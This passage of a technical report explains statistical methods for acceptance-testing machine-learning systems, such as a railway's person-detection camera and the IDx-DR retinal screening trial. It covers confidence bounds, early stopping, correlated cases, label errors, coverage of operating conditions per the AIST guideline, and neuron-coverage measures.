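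The criterion should specify whether "95% confidence" refers to a one-sided bound or a two-sided interval. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so its upper end is stricter than a one-sided 95% bound. With the two-sided interval, the zero-failure test needs 368 encounters instead of 299.

Exact bounds suit counts of independent successes and failures, especially when failures are few. They do not directly apply to an F1-score or to the difference in recall between two groups. For such measures, testers can use the bootstrap. They randomly draw a new sample of the same size from their test results, allowing repeats, and recalculate the measure. They do this at least a thousand times and take the middle 95% of the values as the interval.

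Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, build an acceptance method on the bootstrap. The buyer sets a limit, testers draw a sample that matches the makeup of real use, and the bootstrap gives a 95% interval. The last step is a capability index, adapted from factory quality control:

index = (mean − limit) / (mean − lower end of the interval)

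An index above 1 means that the whole interval lies above the limit. Albertini and colleagues applied the method to two systems in commercial use:

| System | Result | Limit | Bootstrap interval | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates free space on the cargo decks of oil platforms | 35 of 42 images right (83%) | 70% | 71.4% to 92.9% | 1.12 |
| Detects credit card fraud | 8,951 of 9,033 frauds found (99.1%) | 98% | 98.55% to 99.67% | 1.98 |

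They concluded that the cargo system could be considered for deployment with continued monitoring. But with only 42 images, whether the system passes depends on the formula. The exact two-sided 95% interval for 35 correct out of 42 starts at 68.6%, below the limit, while the exact one-sided 95% bound is 71.0%, just above it. The buyer therefore has to choose the formula before the test. The seven errors came from images with shadows, fog on the camera or containers the same colour as the deck, so a few more foggy days in the sample could also have changed the result.

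The fraud system passes by any method, but its published interval looks too wide. A sample of 9,033 frauds should give an interval of roughly 98.9% to 99.3% and an index above 5. The index also rises with test size even if the system is unchanged, so it is a poor way to compare systems tested on different amounts of data.

Albertini and colleagues then interviewed four practitioners, two of whom had led the projects. All four strongly agreed that the bootstrap was suitable, but one doubted that the index added much when a system was far above or below its limit. The interviews are evidence that practitioners find the method plausible, but not that it leads to better decisions.

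The bootstrap has a serious weakness for safety tests. If the camera misses nobody, every resample also contains no misses, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, however few encounters the test included. The railway should use the exact bound for missed people and keep the bootstrap for more complicated measures.

### Stopping a test early

Staged encounters are expensive, so the railway may want to stop testing as soon as the result is clear. Stopping early to reject the system is safe because it cannot let a bad system through. If the plan allows two misses, the system fails at the third, whatever happens in the remaining encounters.

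Stopping a test to accept the system is riskier. Suppose testers run 299 encounters, continue to 473 if they see one miss, and continue to 628 if there have been two by then. Each number is correct if testers commit to it before they start. But using the numbers in succession gives a bad system three chances to pass, which raises the false-acceptance risk for a system at the limit from 5% to about 9%.

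A planned early stop splits the 5% risk between two looks at the data, with at most 2.5% for each. The railway could accept the system after 368 encounters if there were no misses, and otherwise continue to 720 and accept it if there were at most two. A system that misses 0.1% of people would finish at the first look about 69% of the time, saving 260 encounters compared with the 628-encounter plan. In the worst case, the test would take 92 more encounters than that plan. Stopping early makes sense when results arrive one at a time and each is costly. It has little benefit if the supplier can replay all the recorded encounters overnight.

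### Test cases that resemble one another

These numbers all depend on the encounters being independent. Suppose the supplier instead reports 3,000 frames without a miss, 30 from each of 100 encounters. Under the zero-failure rule, this would show a miss rate below 0.1% if the frames were independent, but frames from the same encounter, like the aircraft's successive images of a sign, tend to succeed or fail together.

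The usual correction divides the number of cases by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (cases per group − 1) × correlation within a group

A correlation of 0 means that frames from one encounter are no more alike than frames from different ones, and 1 means that all the frames from an encounter succeed or all fail. At a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5, so the 3,000 frames provide as much evidence as about 194 independent ones. If none of them were misses, they would support a miss rate below roughly 1.5%, not 0.1%. Recording ten times as many frames of the same encounters would raise the equivalent number of independent frames only from 194 to 199.

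Kaur warns that the correction is approximate and that testers should not put the reduced number into the exact formula. They should instead use a statistical model that includes the correlation, such as the beta-binomial. For the railway, counting encounters is simpler, and its criterion is already written that way.

Encounters can also resemble one another. If the railway stages 300 encounters, 30 at each of ten places, and results within each place have a correlation of 0.1, the test provides about as much evidence as 77 independent encounters. Spreading the test over more places, days and people helps more than repeating encounters in the same place. When testers bootstrap such data, they should resample whole places, because resampling single encounters would treat them as independent.

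Reports often leave out the information needed to make this correction. Kaur's example is Anthropic's published account of its Claude 2 model, which produced a response judged harmful on four of 328 test prompts. If each prompt counts as one case, the 95% interval for the share of prompts that produce a harmful response is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of these were harmful. Readers therefore cannot estimate the share of responses that were harmful, which matters more to users.

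### Wrong labels

Labelling errors matter most when they are about as common as the failures the criterion permits. Suppose 1% of the encounters labelled "person on the track" actually show a signal post. A perfect system correctly reports no person in these encounters, but the test counts each one as a miss. Its apparent miss rate is 1%, so it has a 5% chance of passing each of the plans in the earlier table. A system that truly misses 0.5% would pass the 299-encounter test about 1% of the time, instead of 22%. A larger test does not help, because the number of wrong labels grows with the number of encounters.

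If 0.1% of encounters are labelled wrongly, which is one-tenth of the permitted miss rate, a perfect system would fail the 299-encounter zero-failure test 26% of the time. The plans that allow misses are less affected by label errors.

Wrong labels can also hide failures. Suppose 1,000 people appear on the track and the system misses 20 of them, a miss rate of 2%. If the labellers work from the same dark images and overlook 15 of those 20, those 15 drop out of the count. The measured miss rate is then 5 / 985, or about 0.5%.

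Suppliers naturally ask for a review of the apparent misses, but reviewing only those can raise the score and never lower it. The railway should therefore also have people check a random sample of the other cases, including scenes labelled empty. Staging encounters avoids much of the problem, because the test team then knows where each person stood. Labelling errors by a judge model have the same effect.

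### The IDx-DR trial

Medical regulators have long experience with such tests. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes. In 2018 it became the first AI diagnostic system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to work autonomously, meaning that no clinician has to interpret the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Of the 819 who could be fully analysed, 198 had more than mild retinopathy.

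The trial had two main measures: sensitivity, the medical term for recall, and specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the system clears. The paper gives two target values for each, which are easy to confuse:

| | Null hypothesis | Stated endpoint | Measured, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Below 75% | 85% | 87.2% (81.8% to 91.2%) |
| Specificity | Below 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%) |

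According to the abstract, the system exceeded its endpoints of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. In the methods section, those figures are the alternative hypotheses, the performance the researchers assumed when they calculated how many patients they needed. To succeed, the trial had to rule out its null hypotheses, a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, and it ruled out both.

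The measured sensitivity is above 85%, but the lower end of its interval is below 85%. The trial therefore supports a claim that sensitivity is at least about 82%. Showing that it exceeds 85% with the same measured result would have required roughly 900 to 1,000 patients with the disease instead of 198. The specificity result is stronger because its whole interval lies above both targets.

In most other respects the trial is a good model for an acceptance test:

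- **Both risks.** The researchers allowed a 2.5% risk of false acceptance on each measure and planned for at least 85% power. That required 149 patients with the disease and 682 without it.
- **No adjustments.** An outside company locked the system before the trial and kept the results from the manufacturer. There were no interim analyses.
- **Recruitment.** Partway through, the study began to seek out patients at higher risk, to get enough cases of disease. The protocol provided for this and for a correction to specificity, which was 89.5% before the correction.
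- **Missing labels.** Forty patients had no completed expert grading. Abràmoff and colleagues recalculated the results as if the experts would have contradicted the system on every one. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with an interval starting at 76.7%, still above 75%.

Expert readers had assigned the labels by grading photographs. The researchers also checked these labels against retinal scans, which can reveal swelling that photographs miss. Of 19 patients whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina, the readers had identified six from the photographs. When the researchers also used the scans to define disease, sensitivity was 85.9%.

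Another 33 patients had an expert grading but got no result from the system because it rejected their images as too poor. Ten of them had the disease. The main analysis leaves out all 33, and counting the ten as missed would reduce sensitivity to about 83%. Whether it is fair to count them as missed depends on what the clinic does with such patients, for example whether it refers them to an eye doctor.

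Later trials show the same difficulty with performance goals. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a rival system, AEYE-DS, and compares the results with goals of 82% sensitivity and 87% specificity. In the first study, the intervals start at 83.3% and 88.2%, so the results support both goals. In the third, which used a handheld camera, sensitivity was 93% and specificity 89%. Both exceed the goals, but the intervals start at 80% and 85%, so the data do not rule out performance below the goals.

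### What the FDA asks for now

The FDA's draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), recommends that they fix the success criteria, hypotheses, sample size and analysis before the study begins. Evaluations of the main measures typically use two-sided 95% confidence intervals, for instance by comparing the lower end with a performance goal. Conclusions based on the measured value alone are "not generally acceptable" in the main analysis. When a patient contributes several observations, the calculation should account for the correlation between them, for example by using the bootstrap.

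Under the draft, manufacturers should also analyse the cases that a quality filter discards, because these may be the hard ones. The draft gives no general figure for sensitivity or sample size. Manufacturers need a statistically adequate number of patients from a subgroup only if they make a specific claim about it. Otherwise, they should include a reasonable number from each subgroup.

The guidance is not binding and was still a draft in October 2026, when Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it was among the agency's top priorities for the coming 12 months. But systems like IDx-DR already face a binding rule. *Diagnostic Devices*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), requires confidence intervals for every performance measure of retinal diagnostic software. It also forbids manufacturers to treat several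 samples from one patient as independent without adequate justification.

The requirements for generative AI are less settled. In August 2026, FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper asking the public how it should evaluate generative AI medical devices before they reach the market.

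## Setting coverage levels over the conditions of use

If the camera system finds everyone in 299 encounters on sunny afternoons, the railway has good evidence about sunny afternoons and almost none about rainy nights. The coverage level determines how the railway spreads a sample of a given size over the operating domain.

### From a list of conditions to a coverage level

The railway can set the level in five steps:

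1. List the factors in the operating domain that could affect the result, such as light and weather.
2. Split each factor into values.
3. Remove the combinations that cannot occur.
4. Mark the combinations in which a failure is most likely or most harmful.
5. State which combinations the tests must include, how many encounters each needs, and how many misses each may have.

The first step takes the most judgement. The *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2023), from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), warns that a team that overlooks a condition at this step may not notice until the final system test or actual use. But no team can list every condition. If developers could describe every relevant difference, they could write an ordinary program and would gain nothing from machine learning.

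AIST therefore recommends listing differences that require a different output, differences that the specification names (such as pedestrians, bicycles and cars), and conditions likely to reduce performance, such as backlight. Developers can often leave the learning algorithm to handle variation that people can sample fairly but cannot put into words, such as the many ways of writing an 8, and variation that software can easily generate, such as shifted or rotated images.

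The railway might settle on three factors:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Light | Daylight, low sun, twilight, night |
| Weather | Dry, rain, light snow |
| Posture | Upright (standing or walking), low (crouching or lying) |

These make 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 cells, one of which is a low person in rain at night.

In AIST's example for the third step, tests can leave out summer snow in Tokyo, but the system still has to handle winter snow cover, even though it is very rare there. None of the railway's 24 cells is impossible, since the sun can be low while snow is falling. If the railway added season as a factor, it could remove summer snow. It should record a reason for each removal. Otherwise, nobody can tell later whether a cell is empty because it is impossible or because the team found no data, and a supplier could raise its coverage percentage just by declaring awkward cells impossible.

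The strictest plan would require 299 encounters without a miss in each cell, the number that supports 99% recall with 95% confidence. That takes 7,176 encounters across the 24 cells. It would also reject nearly every good system. A system that misses only 0.1% of people in every cell has a 74% chance of passing in any one cell, but passes in all 24 only about once in 1,300 attempts.

A cheaper plan concentrates the tests on the cells the railway has marked as dangerous, here a low person at night in each of the three weathers:

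| Cells | Encounters in each | Misses allowed in each | Total encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night and low posture (3 cells) | 208 | 2 | 624 |
| All others (21 cells) | 20 | 2 | 420 |

If a system misses at most two people in 208 encounters in a dangerous cell, we can be 95% confident that its recall there is at least 97%. A system that misses 0.5% of people in these cells has a 91% chance of passing each one and a 76% chance of passing all three.

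The 20 encounters in each of the other cells can reliably reveal only serious weaknesses. A system that misses 30% of people in a cell would fail there 96% of the time, but one that misses 10% would pass about two times in three. A good system would rarely fail because of the small samples. If it misses 1% of people everywhere, it would fail in at least one of these 21 cells only about 2% of the time.

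### Pairs and larger combinations

The railway could also require less than every combination. Four tests can cover every single value, because the factor with the most values has four. Twelve can cover every pair of values from different factors, as in this plan, which gives the person's posture in each test:

| | Dry | Rain | Light snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Daylight** | Upright | Low | Upright |
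| **Low sun** | Low | Upright | Low |
| **Twilight** | Upright | Low | Upright |
| **Night** | Low | Upright | Low |

The plan covers all 26 pairs (12 of light and weather, 8 of light and posture, and 6 of weather and posture), so its pairwise coverage is 100%. It includes night with rain, night with a low person, and rain with a low person, but never all three together. Half of the 24 cells remain untested, including one that the railway marked as dangerous. A pairwise plan should therefore explicitly add the dangerous cells.

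Pairwise coverage is attractive when there are many factors. Ten factors with four values each have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations but only 45 × 16 = 720 pairs. Each test covers 45 pairs, so a few dozen tests can cover them all. There are 7,680 combinations of three values, and covering them takes at least 64 tests. AIST notes that real projects may have ten or more factors, with thousands or millions of combinations.

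The method comes from ordinary software, where a fault triggered by two settings usually appears every time they occur together, so one test is enough to reveal it. A learned system may fail in a cell only some of the time. A system that misses half the people in a cell has an even chance of passing a single test there. Repeating each of the 12 tests 299 times would take 3,588 encounters and provide much more evidence, but the 12 cells without a test would remain untested.

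The share of tests passed in such a plan also doesn't estimate the system's recall in service, because a third of the 12 tests take place in snow, however rarely it snows on the line.

### The levels in Japan's AIST guideline

AIST's voluntary guideline is one of the few documents that link the strictness of coverage to risk. Developers first determine the component's AI safety level (0, 0.1, 0.2, 1, 2, 3 or 4) from the severity of the possible harm and people's ability to prevent it. For a minor injury, the level is 1 if nobody can prevent it, 0.2 if a human supervisor can, and 0.1 if a person always checks or operates the system.

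The safety level in turn determines how thorough the data work must be, from level 1 to level 3. AIST calls the combinations that developers choose to cover "cases". Data design means choosing the cases, and dataset coverage means having enough unbiased data for each.

| Level | Required from | Data design | Dataset coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety level 0.1 | Cases for each major risk factor, for risk factors that act together, and for serious ones combined with important surroundings | Unbiased samples and enough training and test data for each case; a record of the steps taken against bias |
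| 2 | Safety level 0.2 | Also, in principle, pairwise coverage of the particularly important risk factors | Also the approximate frequency of each value or case, a comparison of the data with it, and a check for bias within each case |
| 3 | Safety level 1 | A coverage standard chosen on engineering grounds, such as every pair or every triple, and stricter for more severe risks | Also an indicator of coverage within each case, such as how far unlisted factors depart from their expected distribution |

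For safety levels 2 to 4, AIST requires coverage level 3 plus additions that it leaves to be worked out. It does not expect anyone to assign safety level 3 or 4 directly to a learned component, and advises redesigning the whole system to reduce the risk instead.

Requirements other than safety can also raise the level. Level 2 is the minimum when a contract clearly requires a particular recall. When law or equivalent social guidelines require fair treatment, AIST asks for level 2 in data design but level 3 in dataset coverage, because biased data are an important cause of unfairness.

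Because a person on the track could die, the guideline refers developers to IEC 61508, an international standard on functional safety. If analysis under that standard gives the camera the lowest safety integrity level, 1, its AI safety level is also 1 and the railway needs level 3. Either the 12-test plan or a requirement to test all 24 cells could qualify as a level 3 standard if the railway could justify the choice. AIST also requires "sufficient" data without giving a number. The levels therefore determine how carefully the parties must reason and what they must record, but the parties must still choose the combinations and calculate the sample sizes.

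If the team cannot find enough examples of a case, AIST allows it to relax the coverage standard, but the team must record what the system integration tests then have to check individually. For the railway, those tests might include staged encounters in snow because the supplier's recordings contain none.

The levels described here come from the third edition, the latest in English. AIST published a fourth edition in Japanese in December 2023 and lists the English version as "to be published".

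### Complete tests and representative tests

A test set can include every condition and still give a misleading overall result. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and a supplier who promises 90% accuracy in Germany. Two experienced testers each choose 1,000 images:

| Test set | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
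|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| Actual mix in Germany | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

Both testers cover dogs and cats, but only the first would accept the system. Wiesbrock concludes that tests must be representative as well as complete, and criticises combinatorial methods such as pairwise testing for ignoring how often each combination occurs.

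Wiesbrock's method assigns a probability to every cell and draws test cases at random accordingly. Estimating millions of probabilities directly would be impractical, so the modeller enters how often each value occurs, such as rain, and describes the main dependencies with simple rules, for example that high-speed lines tend to have gentler curves. Software then calculates the probabilities of the combinations. If it draws "fast" as a train's speed, it also picks an exact speed within that range.

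Because the draws are random, ordinary statistics can determine when to stop testing. Wiesbrock gives two formulas. The first sets the number of tests n from the measured failure rate p̂ and a permitted margin of error d:

n ≥ (z / d)² × p̂

Here z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, and the system passes if p̂ is below the permitted failure rate minus d. If the system never fails, p̂ is zero and the formula requires no tests, so the exact bound is safer for systems that rarely fail.

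The second formula uses the permitted failure rate p₀ and the rate p that the supplier expects, such as half of p₀:

n ≥ [z₁ × √(p(1 − p)) + z₂ × √(p₀(1 − p₀))]² / (p₀ − p)²

In this formula, z₁ depends on the risk of false rejection and z₂ on the risk of false acceptance. For a limit of 1%, an expected rate of 0.5%, a 20% risk of false rejection and a 5% risk of false acceptance, the formula gives about 1,990 encounters. The exact calculation for the same risks gave 1,941.

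Wiesbrock calls false rejection the type 1 error, but in a trial such as IDx-DR's, the type 1 error is false acceptance. A railway that used Wiesbrock's definitions with the usual 5% for type 1 and 20% for type 2 would need only about 1,600 encounters, but a system at the limit would pass one time in five.

The evidence for the method is limited. Wiesbrock cites earlier experiments in which even rough statistical models clearly outperformed combinatorial selection, but describes the demonstration as a simple example and lists a detailed comparison as future work. Wiesbrock's railway model covers tracks, signals, road crossings, weather, a train and cars, but it uses uniform distributions for many values and leaves pedestrian movement to the reader.

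The main objection to purely representative testing is that it misses rare conditions. If a condition occurs in one encounter in 10,000, a representative test of 1,000 encounters has a 90% chance of not including it. The railway would need 200,000 encounters to expect 20 examples. AIST makes the same point about training data, where collecting 100 examples of a one-in-a-million event would require 100 million unbiased samples.

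Such a rare condition hardly affects overall recall, but the people in it may still face an unacceptable risk. Wiesbrock accepts this for groups of people and requires a system to meet the risk limit for each group separately, with tests that reflect the mix of other conditions within that group. In one example, a system is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion and two dark-skinned people in 100 million. With equal numbers of each, its average is roughly at the limit, but its miss rate for dark-skinned people is twice the limit. The railway can apply the same principle to people at night or in snow.

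AIST says the balance depends on the purpose. Developers may need to concentrate on rare, dangerous cases if safety matters most, but they should stay closer to the natural mix if average performance does, because emphasising rare cases in training can make the model worse on common ones. This trade-off does not apply to test sets, because extra night-time encounters cannot harm a finished model. They only distort the average, which testers can correct afterwards.

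### Weighting the results by cell

The correction is to test each cell as much as its own claim requires, then weight its result by how often it occurs in service:

recall in service = sum over all cells of (share of encounters in service × recall in the cell)

The first tester of the dog and cat classifier could weight the results this way to get 3/7 × 85% + 4/7 × 95% = 90.7%, the right answer. But the result for dogs comes from only 100 images, so the weighted figure is about as uncertain as one from 335 randomly chosen images. Weighting could not correct the figure if the tester had no dog images. Wiesbrock recommends the same correction for existing test results and notes that it changes their statistical significance.

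Suppose the railway considers only light and tests 600 encounters in each condition:

| Light | Share of encounters in service | Misses in 600 encounters | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 70% | 1 | 99.8% |
| Low sun | 5% | 12 | 98.0% |
| Twilight | 10% | 6 | 99.0% |
| Night | 15% | 18 | 97.0% |

Without weighting, recall is 98.5%, which would fail the 99% threshold. With weighting it is 99.2%, but the system does not pass yet because the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 1.04%, above the 1% limit. This bound comes from the usual approximation, which is rough with so few misses. Much of the uncertainty comes from daylight, which makes up 70% of the weight but only a quarter of the tests. If the railway tripled the daylight encounters and the miss rate there stayed the same, the bound would fall just below 1%.

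The night result also has to pass on its own. With 18 misses in 600 encounters, the railway cannot confirm recall of at least 97%, so the system would fail a night criterion whatever its overall recall.

The overall verdict can also depend on the shares. If 30% of encounters took place at night and only 55% in daylight, weighted recall would be 98.8%. The shares must be proportions of encounters with people, not of hours or kilometres, because people may be on the track more often at some times than at others. With about 200 encounters a year, the railway would observe a condition with a 1% share only about twice a year. It should therefore fix the shares and their source before the test, and report how much the result changes under other plausible shares.

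Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, build a method around results for separate situations, their term for cells. They tested YOLOv12, an object detector, on images from a 10,000-image set of road scenes with labels for the weather and time of day. These are some of their results for detecting people:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
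| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The overall figure is close to the one for clear days, so it hides the poor result in fog. To estimate recall, Herd and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the results for each situation. Fog at dawn or dusk had 5 successes in 22 results, which gives (5 + 1) / (22 + 2) = 25%. They calculate the uncertainty as 2 divided by the same total, here 24, so it shrinks as real results accumulate.

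The imaginary results stop the estimate from reaching 0% or 100% on very little evidence. The test set had only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it, so the estimated recall is 33%, with an uncertainty of 0.67. The 33% comes mostly from the formula, so nobody should treat it as a measurement.

Combining the situations in proportion to their frequency in the test images again gives 65.3%, but the stated uncertainty is about 21 times as large because it accounts for the lack of data in rare situations and doubt about how often each one occurs. The main benefit is that engineers can see whether to improve the model, because recall is low with little uncertainty, or to run more tests, because recall is adequate but highly uncertain. For fog at dawn or dusk, Herd and colleagues recommend either restricting use or prioritizing further data collection and testing.

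The weakness in fog is probably real. The system found only 5 of 22 people, and the exact 95% confidence interval for that detection rate is about 8% to 45%. But the interval assumes independent results, and the 22 people may come from just a few images.

The method can also use results from service when the conditions are uncertain. If the system misses someone and there is an 80% chance that it was raining, the miss counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 in dry weather. Wrong labels can still skew the estimates. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labelled some clear-day results as fog at dawn, the estimate for fog rose visibly because there were few genuine fog results to outweigh them.

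### What aviation and road rules ask for

Regulators have begun to require a description of the operating domain, but they leave much of the method to developers. In 2025, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes this as the first step and says a second proposal, planned for 2026, would build the general framework into the rules for each area of aviation.

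EASA's guidelines give the AI component its own operational design domain. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), this domain must provide a framework for selecting, collecting and preparing the training data, but there are no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting the objectives. EASA seems to want data that are both complete and representative, since NASA slides list the two together among the aims of EASA's first guidelines. Developers therefore have to define the domain and show that their data fit it, but they can choose how to divide it into cells and whether to cover pairs or every combination.

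The international rules for automated driving adopted in June 2026 take a similar approach. They require simulation, track tests and real-world trials, as UN News reports. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the negotiations, reports that a co-chair said the drafts relied more on safety management, monitoring in service and a safety case than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A manufacturer will probably have to justify its coverage level in the safety case, which is a documented argument that the system is safe enough.

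Official tests may not reveal what a manufacturer has left out. According to a European Commission note in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the scenarios for confirmatory tests depend on the driving feature, its operating domain and the scenarios in the safety case. If the manufacturer overlooked fog, an assessor who works only from its documents may not test for it.

Coverage figures from different manufacturers will also be hard to compare. The working group behind the rules lists a common scheme for describing operating domains among the topics the first versions did not address, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*. One manufacturer could count all rain as a single value while another separates drizzle from downpours, and both could report 100% coverage.

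### How full coverage can mislead

Coverage applies only to the factors on the list. If the railway staged all its encounters with employees who must wear orange safety jackets on the track, it could fill all 24 cells without ever testing a person in dark clothes. The German field experiments with safety jackets showed that clothing can matter a great deal.

AIST's level 2 check could reveal this gap, because testers look at how unlisted factors vary within each case. The railway should also examine the misses for shared features and add any it finds to the list of factors. Counting activated neurons requires no such list, but it would not show that nobody wore dark clothes.

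Cells can also be too coarse. Wiesbrock recommends dividing conditions until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each cell, but admits that nobody can do this systematically with realistic resources. Suppose the camera misses 0.2% of people near lamps at night and 4% of those in unlit places. If 90% of the night tests take place near lamps but only 10% of night encounters in service do, the measured miss rate is about 0.6%, while the true rate is about 3.6%.

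The railway could divide night into lit and unlit places, but every split adds cells and therefore tests. Dividing all 24 cells in two would raise the strictest plan from 7,176 encounters to 14,352. A precaution that needs fewer tests is to choose places and times within each cell at random, in proportion to where and when people appear. The supplier should not make the selection, because it could fill every cell with easy examples.

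Simulation can help fill the remaining cells, and Wiesbrock recommends combining it with random sampling because real, labelled test data take a long time to collect. But simulated snow may lack the flakes that stick to a real lens, and 10,000 images from one snow program may resemble one another as much as repeated encounters at the same place.

UN News reports that the UN rules require virtual test tools to meet credibility criteria. The railway could check its simulator by staging 100 encounters in real snow, recreating them in simulation, and comparing the results one by one. Equal recall would not be enough, because the camera might miss five people in both the real and simulated encounters but not the same five. Until the results match, the railway should report real and simulated encounters separately for each cell and require a minimum number of real ones in the dangerous cells.

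## Coverage of a network's internal activity, and whether it finds faults

Some researchers have tried to do without a list of conditions by measuring coverage inside the network.

Coverage of a network's internal activity is based on code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests execute. If no test runs the line that rejects 30 February, the tests can't show whether that line works. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) notes that a European standard requires tests to execute every statement in some critical space software.

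Code coverage is of little use for testing a learned system because almost every input runs the same code, which multiplies and adds numbers set in training. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that in most of the systems they tested, a single random input executed all the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. They proposed measuring the share of neurons that a set of tests activates instead.

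### Calculating the measures by hand

A neuron is a unit in the network that combines the numbers it receives and passes on a single number, its output. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen activation threshold for at least one test input. Take a network of four neurons and three images:

| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Neuron D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
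| Image 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Image 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

At an activation threshold of 0.5, image 1 activates only neuron A, so coverage is 1 / 4 = 25%. Image 2 adds B and C, which brings coverage to 75%. Image 3 activates A and C again, so coverage stays at 75%, and no image activates D. At a threshold of 0.25, images 1 and 2 would be enough for 100%.

Ma and colleagues proposed finer measures. For k-multisection coverage, testers record the range of each neuron's outputs on the training data, divide it into k equal sections, and count the sections that the tests reach:

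k-multisection coverage = sections reached / (k × number of neurons)

If every neuron's outputs ranged from 0 to 1 in training and k is 4, the network has 16 sections. Image 1 reaches four of them, one per neuron. Image 2 reaches four new ones and image 3 three more, so coverage is 11 / 16 = 69%. Any single image whose outputs stay within the ranges scores 4 / 16. *DeepGini* (2019) points out that almost all single tests therefore have the same coverage, so the measure can compare sets of images but not individual ones.

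Boundary coverage is the share of regions below and above each neuron's training range that the tests reach. Four neurons have eight such regions, and the three images reach none of them. If a fourth image produced an output of 1.2 in neuron D, boundary coverage would be 1 / 8 = 12.5%. Full coverage may be impossible because many networks use neurons that cannot output negative numbers. If such a neuron's lowest output in training was 0, no test can reach the region below its range.

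Other measures involve several neurons at once. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) adapts a strict code coverage rule that requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. In the network version, one neuron must change sign while the others in its layer keep theirs, and a neuron in the next layer must change sign too. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes measures that count combinations of neurons within a layer or paths through several layers. The number of combinations limits this approach, since a layer of 300 neurons, each either on or off, has about 10⁹⁰ possible patterns.

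ISO/IEC included coverage measures for neural networks in its 2020 guidelines, and ISTQB taught them in the first edition of its AI syllabus in 2021.

### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Pei and colleagues altered images so that several networks trained for the same task would disagree, while also trying to activate previously inactive neurons. They found thousands of errors in 15 networks. One driving network, for example, steered into a guardrail when the image was slightly darker. Because the method searched for disagreement as well as coverage, its success doesn't show that coverage helped. Pei and colleagues also warned that high coverage alone may not reveal many errors.

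Ma and colleagues examined coverage more directly by adding adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail, to the ordinary test images of five networks. Coverage rose, and they concluded that higher coverage may indicate a better chance of finding defects. However, adding new images of any kind can raise coverage. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) argued from a preliminary study that adversarial examples occur throughout the space these measures divide up. They thought earlier successes probably came from deliberately searching for errors, not from high coverage.

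Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They used eight networks that read handwritten digits, recognise objects in small photographs or steer a car. They added a term that rewards higher coverage to two standard attacks, then used these attacks to produce 2,095 altered sets from sets of 100 images. For each altered set, they compared the coverage with the share of images that the network got wrong.

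Of 64 correlations, one for each combination of network, attack and activation threshold, 33 were negative and two were strongly positive, both from the same network under the same attack. As the researchers increased the reward for coverage from zero to its highest setting, the attacks' average success rate fell from 65% to 35%.

Raising coverage also distorted the test sets. Harel-Canada and colleagues altered 30 images of each digit until coverage was about 40% higher. The network then classified 45% of the altered images as an 8, the digit whose unaltered images tend to activate the most neurons. The researchers also examined driving images generated by DeepXplore and a similar tool, and found that many had turned completely white, making it impossible to tell which way the car should steer.

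This is good evidence against using neuron coverage as a target when generating tests. It is weaker evidence about test sets of natural images, because all the faults in the study came from attacks that had to trade errors against coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues don't claim the measure is useless. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) re-examines a related finding by Yan and colleagues, that generating tests for coverage is less effective than using the network's gradients, which show how a change to each pixel would change the output.

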